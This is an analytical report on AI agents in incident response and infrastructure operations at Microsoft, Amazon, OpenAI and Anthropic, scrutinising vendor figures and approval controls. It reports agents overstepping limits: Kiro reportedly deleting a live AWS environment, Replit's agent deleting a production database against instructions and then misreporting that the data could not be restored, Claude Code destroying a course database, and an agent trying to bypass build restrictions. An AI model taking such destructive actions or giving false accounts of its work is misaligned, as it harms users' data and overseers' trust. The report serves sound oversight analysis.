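Microsoft's figures for its own services come from four announcements over nine months. The post by vyomnagrani came first, followed by Jain's general-release post, *Announcing general availability for the Azure SRE Agent* (2026), AbdulAziz's *How we build and use Azure SRE Agent with agentic workflows* (2026), and Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026).

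| Date | Spread | Incidents | Hours saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2025 | Not given | Not given | Over 20,000 so far |
| March 2026 | 1,300+ agents | 35,000+ "mitigated" | Over 20,000 "every month" |
| April 2026 | Not given | 35,000+ "handled autonomously" in nine months | 50,000+ in nine months |
| August 2026 | Over 3,000 services | More than 1.5 million in "processing", "up to 50%" resolved without human intervention | Not given |

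The April and August counts in the incidents column measure different things, so the more than fortyfold increase between them almost certainly overstates how much the agent's work grew. An agent can process an incident without mitigating it, for example by only attaching a summary.

The March and April figures are probably the same count, described differently. If so, it's unclear whether a person approved the fixes. AbdulAziz writes that the agent "handled" the incidents autonomously, but he describes human approval checks and says the agent resolves "some issues" autonomously. An agent that investigates without help and then waits for an engineer to accept its fix could plausibly count as having handled the incident autonomously. The 35,000 may therefore include some fixes that people approved and some that nobody did.

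The "up to 50%" in August is a maximum, which could describe the best service, the best month or the easiest type of incident. Microsoft doesn't specify which. If agents resolved half of 10,000 incidents at one service and 2% of 990,000 at all the others, Microsoft could truthfully announce "up to 50%", although agents resolved only about 2.5% overall.

A rough check against the April figure suggests that the average was probably well below 50%. Half of 1.5 million is 750,000. If the agent had handled 35,000 incidents by early April, it would have had to resolve another 715,000 in the 142 days before the August announcement, or about 5,000 a day. It averaged about 130 a day in the nine months before April, so its pace would have had to increase 39-fold while the number of deployments perhaps little more than doubled, from 1,300 agents to 3,000 services. The average could still have been close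 to 50% if the April count was much narrower than the August one.

At the low end, 35,000 is 2.3% of 1.5 million. If the August total covers the earlier months and nobody approved or acted in those 35,000 incidents, the share resolved without a person is between 2.3% and 50%. That range is too wide to be much use. It also counts only incidents that the agent processed, and Microsoft hasn't said how many others it had.

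The reported hours are also hard to reconcile. The words "every month" were in the first version of Jain's post, not added in a later edit. But if the agent had saved 20,000 hours in both February and March, those two months would account for 40,000 of the 50,000 hours that AbdulAziz reported for nine months, leaving 10,000 for the other seven. Microsoft had already claimed over 20,000 by mid-November. A single month of 20,000 hours could fit these totals, but a steady 20,000 a month doesn't, unless the 50,000 is a large understatement. Perhaps somebody mistakenly reused the November total as a monthly rate.

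Even the 50,000 hours saved is modest for a company of Microsoft's size. At 160 working hours a month, it equals the time of about 35 full-time engineers. The saving averages about 1.4 hours for each of the 35,000 incidents, which is believable, though some of it presumably came from incidents where the agent only helped.

The figures are much better evidence that the agent is widely used than that it works autonomously. An agent connected to over 3,000 services is well past a pilot, even if some of those services use it only for summaries. Microsoft's own teams also use it on Azure SRE Agent itself. In *What's new in Azure SRE Agent in the GA release*, dchelupati (2026) writes that it investigates the team's regressions and sorts its errors every day. The agent also probably resolved about 50% of some group of incidents at Microsoft without a person. If those were production incidents, that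 would go beyond Microsoft's advice to customers, but some may have come from test systems, where Microsoft recommends Autonomous mode.

### Three minutes at Azure App Service

AbdulAziz gives separate results for two product groups. At Azure Container Apps, the agent's root cause analyses covered over 90% of incidents, and 89% of engineers' responses to them were positive. This is strong evidence that the agent investigates most of that team's incidents, but weaker evidence that its analyses are correct, because an engineer may like an analysis that contains useful clues but names the wrong cause. AbdulAziz quotes an engineer who credits the agent for both correct causes and useful clues. AbdulAziz doesn't give the number of responses, and engineers may not have rated every analysis.

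In the other result, Azure App Service, which hosts web applications, cut its time to mitigate live incidents from an average of 40.5 hours, when only people worked on them, to 3 minutes. Google's engineers typically have five minutes just to acknowledge an alert, so a 3-minute mitigation probably means the agent often acts without waiting for approval.

However, the 40.5 hours can't be typical of urgent outages, which engineers would not leave for most of two days. The average probably includes many minor incidents that waited until somebody was free. The agent starts at once, so much of the improvement could come from removing that wait, with little change in the labour involved. It's also unclear whether the two numbers cover the same kinds of incident. If the 3 minutes covers only faults for which the team has given the agent a standard fix, the figures compare easy incidents with all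 incidents.

The average could also be short even if the worst outages were long. If a company mitigated 10,000 small incidents in 3 minutes each and one large one in 24 hours, its average would be about 3.1 minutes. In November 2026, an outage of roughly 24 hours disrupted Outlook, Exchange and Copilot. According to Observer's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Offers Companies $7,500 in Credits* (2026), Microsoft declared a "Code Red" to prevent a repeat and wants its engineers to be able to restore service worldwide within an hour. It's unclear whether Azure SRE Agent covered the affected systems.

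### The missing breakdown

Microsoft could settle most of these questions by publishing a table of incidents by severity, service and action. The severity data would show whether the agent resolves outages that customers notice or mainly minor alerts. Figures for every service, including those where the agent resolved nothing, would let readers calculate a median instead of relying on "up to 50%".

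The agent's action matters most, because restarting a program, rolling back a release, closing a duplicate alert and approving a request for more capacity could all count as resolving an incident but differ greatly in difficulty and risk. The engineer AbdulAziz quotes particularly praises the agent's help with quota requests. People previously handled these by hand, and the help is useful, but it isn't outage response.

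The table would also need a count of repeat incidents. In Microsoft's 3:47 am example, the restart lowers memory use but doesn't fix the cause of the increase, and the agent had already seen a restart fix a similar problem in January. If the app has a memory leak that triggers an incident every week, an agent in Autonomous mode could resolve 52 incidents a year without fixing the leak. None of the four announcements includes the number of reopened incidents, wrong diagnoses or fixes that made things worse.

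Microsoft probably has much of this data. The agent logs every command with its trigger and result, and by November 2025 its customer dashboard separated incidents the agent had assisted with from those it had mitigated.

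## Amazon: incident investigation and agent-made infrastructure changes

AWS DevOps Agent investigates incidents. Amazon sells it to customers of its cloud platform, AWS, and uses it in parts of its own business. Amazon also makes Kiro, a coding agent that can edit software and the files that describe infrastructure. It increasingly connects the two agents, because many fixes require diagnosing a problem and then editing a file.

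### From an alarm to a mitigation plan

An investigation usually starts with an alarm or a support ticket. According to AWS's *Autonomous incident response*, the agent first compares the new incident with those it is already investigating, typically looking back 20 minutes. If the components, region and timing suggest a common cause, it adds the new incident to the existing investigation. One faulty release can set off dozens of alarms, so grouping them avoids a lot of duplicate work. Engineers can separate incidents that the agent has wrongly linked.

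The agent then reads metrics, logs, code and deployment records, and tests possible causes against them. In a worked example from AWS, a rise in server errors triggers an alarm. The agent finds that recently deployed code is sending a database more writes than it can accept. After about four minutes, it posts the cause and the responsible code change to the team's chat, and suggests adding capacity or rolling back.

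The agent writes a mitigation plan for each cause it identifies. AWS says each plan includes the actions to take, a way to check that they worked and a way to reverse them.

Help Net Security's *AWS gives DevOps teams an AI investigator for firewall incidents* (2026) describes how AWS's agent diagnoses blocked network traffic from firewall logs, routing tables and recent configuration changes. In one of AWS's scenarios, a list of forbidden domains blocks the traffic. Taking a domain off the list would restore the traffic, but somebody may have put it there for a good reason, and knowing why the current settings exist can be the hardest part of planning a fix. The agent tries to recommend a fix that matches the intended design, which it infers from the deployed configuration and recent changes. If nobody recorded the reason for the block, the agent probably can't work it out.

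### Whether the agent can carry out the plan

AWS released the agent to all customers on 31 March 2026, advertising that it "resolves and proactively prevents incidents", but at that point a person or another tool had to apply the fix. AWS advised customers to give the agent read-only permissions.

Since 25 August, the agent has been able to make changes. AWS's *What's new* calls these changes "directed actions", which are operations that a person explicitly asks the agent to perform. They are off by default, and AWS's audit log records each approval and action along with the person who approved it.

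Three days later, Takayama, an outside engineer, tried the feature twice using AWS's demonstration faults (*I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, 2026). In one attempt, he deleted a firewall rule that let an application reach its database. The agent produced a plan to restore the rule but couldn't carry it out, because AWS's list of supported actions didn't include that operation. In the other, the network was missing a route. The agent asked for approval to add it and did so after Takayama approved, and the application recovered.

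The permissions behind this have several layers. AWS's ready-made policy for the agent permits almost everything except identity and account management, which Takayama found rather broad. But the agent never works with all of those permissions at once. For each approved change, AWS issues temporary credentials that cover only that operation on those resources. The agent also refuses some requests even when a person has approved them:

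- It won't delete resources such as servers, databases and storage.
- It won't alter the permission boundaries that limit what it can do itself.
- It won't pass a role to another service, since that service could then act with permissions the agent lacks.

Microsoft's agent also won't delete things, but teams can let it make other changes without approval. AWS's agent pauses for approval before every change, which puts it at L2 on Google's scale. It is more limited than Google's L2 in that a person has to request the action as well as approve it.

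AWS announced AWS Ops Agent, a successor to DevOps Agent, at its re:Invent conference in late 2026. According to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent*, an AWS vice president said it can review changes before production and "help investigate and resolve issues". That wording doesn't make clear whether it can act without approval. AWS's *Document history*, in entries up to 11 November, lists no setting that removes the approval step from DevOps Agent, so Ops Agent probably kept that step.

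Customers can still build a system that acts on its own. Since June, DevOps Agent has been able to delegate work to a customer's own agents, which have whatever permissions the customer gives them. AWS has published a guide to using this setup for "controlled self-healing" of Kubernetes clusters. The guide's first example is an agent that doubles a program's memory limit. That fix may work well when nothing else is changing, but it could conflict with a release in progress. Google's Actus checks for such conflicts before every fix, whereas AWS customers have to build the check themselves.

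Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, used conventional fault-injection software rather than the agent to shut down more than 900 servers in a disaster test in Mexico, while synthetic traffic ran. DevOps Agent collected the evidence and wrote the report for regulators, without changing anything in production. These tests used to occupy more than 70 engineers on one call, followed by over two weeks of investigation. Nubank says they now need 43% less engineering effort.

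### Nine teams at Amazon Ads

Amazon's most useful internal figures come from nine teams in its advertising business, where an average of 86% of tickets received an automated root cause analysis. Investigation time fell by 58% and mean time to resolution by 33%. AWS attributes these figures to Amazon's internal data for the United States and Canada in April and May 2026.

Resolution time fell less than investigation time because the agent shortened only the investigation. After the diagnosis, somebody still has to choose a fix, get it reviewed, release it and check the result. Suppose a ticket used to take 100 minutes and those later steps take as long as before. For a 58% cut in investigation time to shorten the whole ticket by 33%, investigation must have taken about 57 of the 100 minutes. The other 43 minutes would remain even if the diagnosis were instant. With investigation cut to 24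 minutes, the ticket takes 67.

That split is only an estimate. The 58% may cover only the tickets that the agent analysed, in which case investigation originally took a larger share of the time. Engineers may also have spent longer on later steps, such as checking the agent's conclusions.

The 86% is a share of tickets investigated. Amazon doesn't report how many of the analyses were right, how many tickets there were, or what period it used for comparison. It says the number of incidents stayed stable and therefore calls the improvements "pure efficiency gains". A stable count makes it less likely that the times were faster because there were fewer incidents, though the incidents could still have been easier. It also means that the agent's advice on preventing incidents, which AWS promotes heavily, had no visible effect over those two months.

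Most customers outside Amazon report larger improvements. All the figures below come from AWS's own pages, and AWS describes the university's result as coming from a single investigation.

| Organisation | Cut in time to resolve | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon Ads | 33% | Average across nine teams over two months |
| Deriv, an online broker | Over 40% | Average, period not given |
| Applied Data Finance, a lender | 64% | Average fell from 9.07 to 3.25 hours |
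| Western Governors University | 77% | One incident, compared with an estimate |
| Habby, a games publisher | 80% | Average fell from about 2 hours to 20 minutes |

AWS chose which customers to feature, so these are probably some of its better results. Small teams like Habby's may also gain more because they have fewer specialists to call on. The 33% cut in resolution time at Amazon Ads seems the best guide to what a large operator can expect. That makes resolution 1.5 times as fast, far below the "3–5x faster incident resolution" that an AWS vice president claims in Help Net Security's *Amazon sends AI agents into pen testing and DevOps* (2026), which would require a cut of 67% to 80%.

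### Accuracy of 94% and 84%

During the agent's preview period, the vendor also reported up to 75% lower time to resolution and 94% accuracy in finding root causes. InfoQ's *AWS Announces General Availability of DevOps Agent for Automated Incident Investigation* quotes a developer repeating these figures. They are weak evidence because they come from the vendor, without the number of incidents or a description of who judged the answers.

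Audible, the audiobook company that Amazon owns, reports 84% accuracy in production and says this is improving each month. At 84%, the agent names the wrong cause in 16 of every 100 incidents, nearly three times as many as the 6 at 94%. The two figures may be based on different definitions of accuracy. Preview customers may also have tried the agent on faults they already understood. Commonwealth Bank of Australia, for example, tested it on a fault its engineers had recreated.

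Audible says the agent beat "human-only efforts" in 81% of cases and saved over 100 minutes per incident. It was no faster in the other 19%, which may include incidents where the agent named the wrong cause and an engineer lost time on it, but Audible doesn't break the figure down. An agent that is wrong 16 times in 100 is still very useful to an engineer who can recognise a bad diagnosis, but it would regularly change the wrong thing if it applied its own fixes.

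### One edited line, one deleted database

An agent can also change a cluster by editing the files that describe it. Terraform, a widely used infrastructure-as-code tool, reads these files and changes the live resources to match.

Take the database behind the password service from the earlier example, and suppose its storage is unencrypted. An engineer or an agent changes one setting in the file from `storage_encrypted = false` to `storage_encrypted = true`. The change then goes through these steps:

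1. The author opens a pull request, which asks a colleague to review the edited file.
2. Terraform compares the file with its record of the live resources and prints a plan. AWS can't switch on encryption for an existing database of this type, so the plan lists one resource to create and one to destroy.
3. A person reads the plan and approves it.
4. Terraform applies the plan. It deletes the old database and creates an encrypted one with nothing in it.

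Unless the team has a backup or has protected the database against deletion, every user's password record is lost. The safe method is to first make an encrypted copy of the data, then move the service to it.

A reviewer who looks only at the edited file sees one changed word, apparently an improvement. The plan shows the deletion, but a plan for a large system can list hundreds of changes, and a busy reviewer can miss one. A coding agent is good at producing the edit, but the fact that this database holds the only copy of something may not be recorded in any file.

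### Where agents enter the process

Amazon has agents for most of these steps. In an example pipeline from AWS, DevOps Agent writes a mitigation plan, and Kiro follows it to edit the infrastructure file and open a pull request. A developer reviews the pull request, and merging it starts the deployment. Property Finder, a property-listings company, has a similar setup. AWS says the company now gets from an alert to a pull request with a proposed fix in 14 minutes, and that detection alone used to take two to three days.

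In June 2026, AWS also added a preview feature to DevOps Agent that reviews code changes before release. It can recommend blocking a change, deploying it with caution or deploying it normally. Deriv runs the review on every pull request and says the review caught a missing database permission that would have failed silently in production. If Kiro writes a change and DevOps Agent reviews it, a developer may be tempted to approve it without reading it closely.

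Amazon Ads is experimenting with taking that developer out of the process. Its team has begun connecting other agents that use DevOps Agent's analysis and plan to "propose and ship fixes autonomously". This is the clearest sign that Amazon is trying out agent-made changes to its own services without human approval, but Amazon hasn't published results.

A directed action doesn't change the Terraform file. If the agent raises a server limit from 10 to 20 during an incident and nobody updates the file, Terraform will set the limit back to 10 the next time somebody applies the file, perhaps bringing the incident back. Fixing the file through Kiro takes longer but avoids this.

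Reviewing pull requests protects production only if the agent can't change it any other way. AWS's example pipeline lets Kiro run shell commands without asking. If the machine running Kiro also held credentials for production, Kiro could change live systems before anyone saw the pull request. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Coding Tools at AWS re:Invent, Including Bug-Finding Project C2* describes an AWS experiment in which an agent, trying to finish a build, attempted to bypass restrictions to obtain a software package.

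Amazon doesn't appear to have published how many infrastructure changes its agents write, how many of those changes engineers accept, or how many go live without approval. The closest figures are for software in general. At re:Invent 2026, an AWS speaker said that teams which had reorganised their work around agents saw a median fourfold improvement in velocity, after an initial drop. He said dozens of teams now release code at least ten times faster than in 2025, but gave no further details of the study. Google also projects a fourfold increase in its own development speed. If infrastructure changes grow at a similar rate, reviewers will have much less time for each plan.

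### The 13-hour interruption at AWS

InfoQ's report on DevOps Agent quotes a Reddit user who asked whether it was the agent that had "dropped a production environment last month". The user probably meant Kiro.

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that an AWS system used by customers was interrupted for 13 hours in mid-December 2025. Four people familiar with it told the newspaper that engineers had let the AI agent Kiro make changes, and that it had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Employees also said that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the people using them. The engineers involved did not need the second person's approval that is normally required. A senior employee called the outages small but "entirely foreseeable".

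Amazon published a reply that blamed user error. It said a misconfigured role had given the engineer broader permissions than expected, and the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts. Amazon said the event affected only one of its 39 regions, in mainland China, and only Cost Explorer, a service where customers look up their AWS spending. Computing, storage and databases kept running, and no customer contacted AWS about the interruption. Amazon still introduced further safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access.

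The newspaper also reported a second disruption involving an Amazon AI tool. Amazon rejected the claim that this one had affected AWS.

Both accounts of the December event can be true. Amazon told the newspaper that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence, so it accepts that they were involved. The excessive permissions made the deletion possible, and would have been a problem with a human operator too, but they don't explain the decision to delete a live environment. Deleting and recreating is a sensible way to repair a test system, and an agent that learned to do this on test systems may not notice that customers are using the live one. An engineer could make the same mistake. One incident can't establish whether Kiro makes it more often, and Amazon said it had seen no evidence that errors were more common with AI tools.

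It's also unclear from either account whether the engineer approved the deletion. If Kiro asked for authorisation and the engineer gave it, perhaps without reading the request carefully, a person made the final decision. If the engineer had turned off authorisation requests, the agent made it alone. Which of these happened determines whether the event counts as L2 or L3 on Google's scale.

Peer review would help in either case if the reviewer saw the planned deletion before it happened. DevOps Agent's refusal to delete resources protects better against this failure because it doesn't depend on anyone paying attention.

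### Extra sign-off for AI-assisted changes

In March 2026, the Financial Times reported on a meeting about outages at Amazon's online shop, a separate business from AWS. A briefing note described a trend of incidents and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the contributing factors. According to the newspaper, senior executive Dave Treadwell told staff that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes.

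Amazon disputed the report. It said the meeting was part of its regular operational reviews, none of the incidents involved AI-written code, and only one involved AI tools. In that case, Amazon said, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. So the reported sign-off rule is evidence of concern inside the company, but it doesn't show that agents had been making unsafe changes by themselves. It's also unclear how widely Amazon applied the rule.

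In the wiki incident, the tool apparently only gave advice. Read-only agents can't break anything directly, but an engineer who trusts a wrong answer from one can. A rule for AI-assisted code would miss this case. Extending the rule to all AI-assisted work would cover it, but would also send nearly every change to a small number of senior people if most engineers consult an AI tool every day.

### Deletions at smaller firms

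Smaller firms have lost production data in ways that are easier to reconstruct, since the people responsible described what happened in public.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out Replit, a service whose agent builds and runs applications. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies, even though he had told it to make no further changes. He had given that instruction only in the conversation, and the agent still had permission to delete the database. The agent then wrongly reported that the data couldn't be restored, but Lemkin recovered it with a rollback. Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones, so that an agent experimenting with an application would no longer work on live data.

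Alexey Grigorev's loss in early 2026 involved Terraform. He runs DataTalks.Club, an online community that teaches data engineering, and was using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to add another website to the same infrastructure. He had changed computers and left Terraform's record of the live resources on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated every resource as new and began creating duplicates. Grigorev stopped it and asked the agent to remove the duplicates.

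During the clean-up, the agent loaded the old record, which listed the real course platform, and then used Terraform's destroy command to delete everything on the list. This removed the production database and its automatic backups, including about 1.9 million rows of students' answers. AWS's support staff found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see in his own account and restored it about a day later.

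The agent was trying to remove duplicates that did need removing, and the destroy command would have done this cleanly if the record had listed only duplicates. A person who read the list before running the command would probably have recognised the course database. Grigorev now reviews every Terraform plan himself and runs any destructive command by hand.

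## OpenAI and Anthropic: models that help run their own infrastructure

OpenAI and Anthropic use their own language models to help look after the machines that train and run those models. Training a large model occupies thousands of GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic, for weeks or months. Serving the finished model means running it to answer users' requests, whose volume changes by the hour. Both companies also have more ordinary infrastructure, such as systems that build and test new code.

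Neither company appears to have published incident totals like Microsoft's. They have mostly described particular jobs, and have also published some measurements of how their researchers use agents. In the most candid account, an Anthropic engineer described a type of outage that the company's model, Claude, kept misdiagnosing.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and its own launch

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its coding agent Codex, on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes it as the company's first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". According to the introduction, engineers used early versions of the model to help debug its training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results.

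Further down, the page describes a more modest role for Codex. The research team used it to monitor and debug the training run. The agent tracked patterns over the course of training, proposed fixes, and built tools that let researchers compare the new model's behaviour with that of earlier models. This work is investigation and advice, and OpenAI doesn't mention the agent restarting the run or replacing failed machines. The introduction uses the word "manage" for deployment, but the fuller account says only that early versions helped the team "support" the deployment of later ones.

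OpenAI's strongest operational claim is about the launch itself. It says GPT-5.3-Codex was helping the team by "dynamically scaling GPU clusters" as traffic surged, and by keeping response times stable. At least three arrangements would fit that description:

| Arrangement | What the model does | Who decides to add GPUs | Level on Google's scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct control | Watches traffic and issues the scaling commands | The model | L3 |
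| Control with approval | Proposes each change and makes it once an engineer accepts | An engineer | L2 |
| Scripting | Writes or adjusts a program that does the scaling | A rule in the program | L3, but through fixed-rule automation |

Perhaps fixed autoscaling rules handled the normal swings in traffic, and engineers turned to Codex when traffic changed in ways the rules didn't cover. The most literal reading is that Codex controlled the scaling directly, but it is mainly a tool for writing code. Clusters already have autoscaling rules that react quickly and cost almost nothing to run, so it would be odd to have a language model make every adjustment.

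OpenAI doesn't say who set GPT-5.3-Codex's limits, which matters more for GPUs than for ordinary servers because GPUs are scarce. Adding them to a busy service often means taking them from other work, such as serving another model's users or running a researcher's experiment. An agent limited to a reserve of 50 GPUs has a small and fairly safe job, but one that can take any GPU in the company has to judge whose work matters most. The announcement doesn't include a cap, an approval rule or the number of scaling actions, so it doesn't establish that the model worked at L3.

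OpenAI's statement in September 2026 that people still decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy systems" slightly clarifies in what sense GPT-5.3-Codex managed its own deployment. In context, the statement probably refers to big decisions, such as whether to release a model, and not to each added GPU. It is therefore unlikely that GPT-5.3-Codex decided that its own launch should go ahead.

### Human help on longer tasks

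That statement comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which also measures how much help agents need. Over six months, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person 4 to 8 hours. An automated classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes.

The figure covers only successes, so the share of all tasks that agents complete alone is lower than it may first appear. As a hypothetical example, if researchers hand over 100 such tasks, and the agents succeed at 70 but people step in during 40 of those, the agents complete 30 of the 100 without help. The unaided share must be under 50% whatever the success rate.

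However, a long task offers many chances to intervene, and an agent that needs one short correction in six hours still does most of the work. The figure is also weak evidence about on-call work, where the job is often to stop harm within minutes. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build research infrastructure. Some of these tasks were therefore infrastructure work, but OpenAI doesn't report a separate intervention rate for them.

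OpenAI's account of its internal technical support provides better evidence about infrastructure. Several teams held office hours to help researchers with experiments that weren't working. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. Posts also fell in one of the main channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help. As far as OpenAI knows, the questions didn't move to another channel staffed by people.

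Researchers were running more experiments over the same period, which should have produced more questions. OpenAI's staff report that agents are very good at troubleshooting research infrastructure, and this probably explains much of the drop in questions, though better systems may have helped too. So agents seem to have taken over a real part of the infrastructure teams' job, but that part is explaining why experiments crashed, which is far from controlling the cluster.

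OpenAI's usage figures are harder to interpret. The company sorted its agents' output using a list of research activities from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and found notable growth in technical help and in monitoring runs. But an agent that writes a status note every minute produces a lot of text and may save very little labour. OpenAI also reports that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Agents may have done less than three quarters of the work, since a researcher might set four agents on the same problem and discard three of the answers.

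### First responder for failed builds

Anthropic's most detailed account of an operations agent concerns the company's build and test system, which compiles and tests each proposed code change before it can be merged into the main codebase. A failure of this system can stop many engineers from working without affecting customers, which makes it a sensible place to try out an agent.

Anthropic's *Claude on call*, by Sachin Malhotra, an engineer on the team that runs this system, describes Claude as its first responder. The agent works in Slack, the company's workplace chat, and handles a failure roughly like this:

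1. Conventional monitoring rules raise an alert. When a service is new, Claude studies its first few days of data and suggests better rules.
2. Claude compares the alert with written criteria and decides whether to page the on-call engineer or leave it until morning.
3. If the alert becomes an incident, a coordinating agent starts several sub-agents. They search sources such as logs, recent code changes and the Kubernetes cluster in parallel, and the coordinator combines their findings into a report.
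4. Claude suggests a fix or writes one, and engineers can question its reasoning or add their own theories in the chat.
5. After the fix, Claude checks that the system has recovered, records what happened in a notes file and includes the incident in a summary for the next engineer on call.

People can also start the process themselves. Malhotra describes a colleague messaging him at 10 pm because about 44 tests on a new service weren't running. Malhotra asked Claude, which found that the tests had disappeared when somebody turned on a feature flag that morning, and that it was safe to turn the flag off. He asked his colleague to do so, and three minutes later Claude confirmed that the error rate was back to normal. Malhotra would previously have expected this to take him an hour. Claude diagnosed the problem and checked the result, but one person chose the fix and another applied it, which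 is L1 on Google's scale.

Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens, and in the fastest cases it identifies the cause within 4 minutes. Google's AI Alert takes about two minutes, but it responds to production outages, where an engineer has usually started investigating well before 14 minutes have passed. That delay matters less when the fault is in a test system.

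Malhotra also writes that Claude produced the first situation report in every recent incident "that had one". This excludes incidents without a report, so it doesn't show that Claude investigated every recent incident. It also doesn't show how often the reports were right, and Malhotra acknowledges that Claude sometimes needs correcting.

### What Claude may change

In the build system, Claude mostly leaves changes to people. It tells engineers when they need to move work off part of the Kubernetes cluster and gives them instructions for adding capacity. Most often, it writes a code fix and opens a pull request, which the on-call engineer reviews, merges and deploys. Anthropic requires a named human owner for every pull request and approval before any merge. Anthropic's setup kit for customers produces an agent with read-only access.

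The exception is a separate agent that Malhotra built for releases. It sends a small part of the traffic to the new code, watches for problems, and automatically raises or lowers that share through a feature flag. Malhotra doesn't mention anyone approving the individual steps, so this looks like L3 for one narrow and easily reversed type of change. Amazon's release pipelines did something very similar with fixed rules by 2021, so the language model adds something only if it detects problems that their alarms would miss.

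This release agent has Malhotra's own permissions, so unless he added further limits, it could do anything he can. Amazon employees described the same arrangement when they discussed the 13-hour interruption at AWS.

Claude also decides whether to wake somebody up, which doesn't change production but could prolong a failure. Malhotra's sample rule tells Claude to page the engineer if errors exceed 2% for more than five minutes outside a known release window, and otherwise to write a note. Taken literally, the rule would produce only a note if a faulty release broke 30% of requests during the window, although releases are a common cause of failures. The team presumably has other rules, and Claude might treat a 30% error rate as serious whatever the rule says. Malhotra doesn't report how often Claude left an alert until morning that should have woken someone, which one would need to know to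 judge how well it makes this decision.

### Twenty-two images

Malhotra's agent looks after an internal system, while Alex Palcuie works on the systems that serve Claude to customers. He has found the model very useful there but not ready to take over. In his talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, which QCon London (2026), a software conference, lists for 17 March, he asks whether Claude fixes Anthropic's incidents and answers no. If it could, he says, his team might not need to hire so many people. Still, since January he had been turning to Claude before opening his monitoring dashboards.

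He considers Claude superhuman at gathering evidence. His best example is from New Year's Eve, when requests to one of Anthropic's models started failing with internal errors. Claude searched the last hour of errors and within seconds found an unhandled exception, an error the program had no instructions for handling, in the image-processing code. The code had been live for weeks, so Claude looked at the failing requests to see what was new. The bug appeared when a request contained exactly 22 images.

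About 200 accounts had started sending such requests at roughly the same time that night. Claude found that they belonged to a group of about 4,000 accounts with the same email pattern, created at a rate of nine a minute. The other 3,800 hadn't sent any requests. Claude concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie says he would have reported a bug to the API team, which handles the interface that customers' software uses, rather than call in the account-abuse team on New Year's Eve.

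The bug still needed fixing, whoever had triggered it. But Claude found a second problem that an experienced engineer would have missed, by running another query whenever an answer looked odd. Palcuie had written it instructions explaining how a request travels through Anthropic's systems, and a company-wide file listed where to find the data.

In another incident, Palcuie was reading crash logs by hand when a colleague, who had been on the team for two or three months and hadn't completed on-call training, gave the same logs to Claude. Claude identified the file, the line and the error message before Palcuie had finished two pages.

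### A broken cache that looks like heavy traffic

Claude did much worse at a type of outage that Palcuie says happens quite often. A language model writes its answer one token, or fragment of text, at a time. Each new token depends on everything before it, so the servers store the intermediate results in a "key-value cache" instead of recomputing them. Without the cache, the model would have to process about 500,000 tokens (1 + 2 + 3 + ... + 1,000) for a 1,000-token text, instead of processing each token once.

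If the cache breaks, the servers have to reprocess a lot of prompts. On Palcuie's graph, requests roughly double just as errors appear, and later both fall together. Claude concluded from this graph every time that demand had risen and Anthropic needed more servers. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. The extra load was a result of the broken cache, not the cause of the outage.

An agent with permission to carry out its own advice would have added servers, using up scarce GPUs while the cache stayed broken. The extra servers might have absorbed some of the reprocessing and reduced errors. An agent that only checked whether the alert had cleared, as Google's AI Operator does, could then have recorded the wrong diagnosis as a success. Engineers can tell the two causes apart by checking whether customers are sending more requests or the servers are repeating old work.

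Palcuie could prevent this mistake by adding a note to Claude's instructions, but he expected Claude to keep confusing correlation with causation in situations the notes didn't cover. He also worried that new colleagues would believe the capacity explanation because they hadn't seen the outage before.

OpenAI had a more encouraging result with a cache problem during the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex. Its engineers used Codex to work out why the system was reusing too few stored results. They already knew that the cache was performing badly, which made the problem easier than Palcuie's outages, where the hard part was realising that the cache was involved at all.

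His talk is strong evidence that Claude could make this mistake repeatedly in early 2026, but he doesn't give an error rate across all incidents. Anthropic has since released stronger models and doesn't appear to have repeated the comparison publicly. The agent may also handle build system faults better, since many of them probably come from a recent change that it can find by searching.

Palcuie's method allows for wrong answers. If Claude links the errors to a recent release and a rollback is easy, he suggests rolling back and checking whether the errors drop. He also uses Claude to draft incident reports, but finds it jumps to a single cause. His team therefore tells it to mark anything uncertain, and a person has to resolve every mark before the report becomes official. Malhotra's team lets Claude automatically add its conclusions to the notes file, which it reads at the start of each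 new investigation, so a wrong cause recorded there could mislead it later.

Palcuie places Anthropic at level 3 on a scale that he adapted from self-driving cars. At this level, which is different from Google's L3, people and AI share the response. Removing people from it would be his level 4. According to his speaker biography, when Claude goes down, he has to fix it without Claude. Anthropic could reduce this problem by running a separate copy of the model for its engineers, but a fault in shared software might stop both copies.

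### The 26% index

In September 2026, Anthropic published a much broader figure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that this share was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February.

The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works without a person. At AL3, Claude "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, so about 64% or more was collaboration. Ghaffary writes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Claude collaborates on about 90% of the work, which seems to combine the two levels. Anthropic found that no area of the R&D it measured was at AL5.

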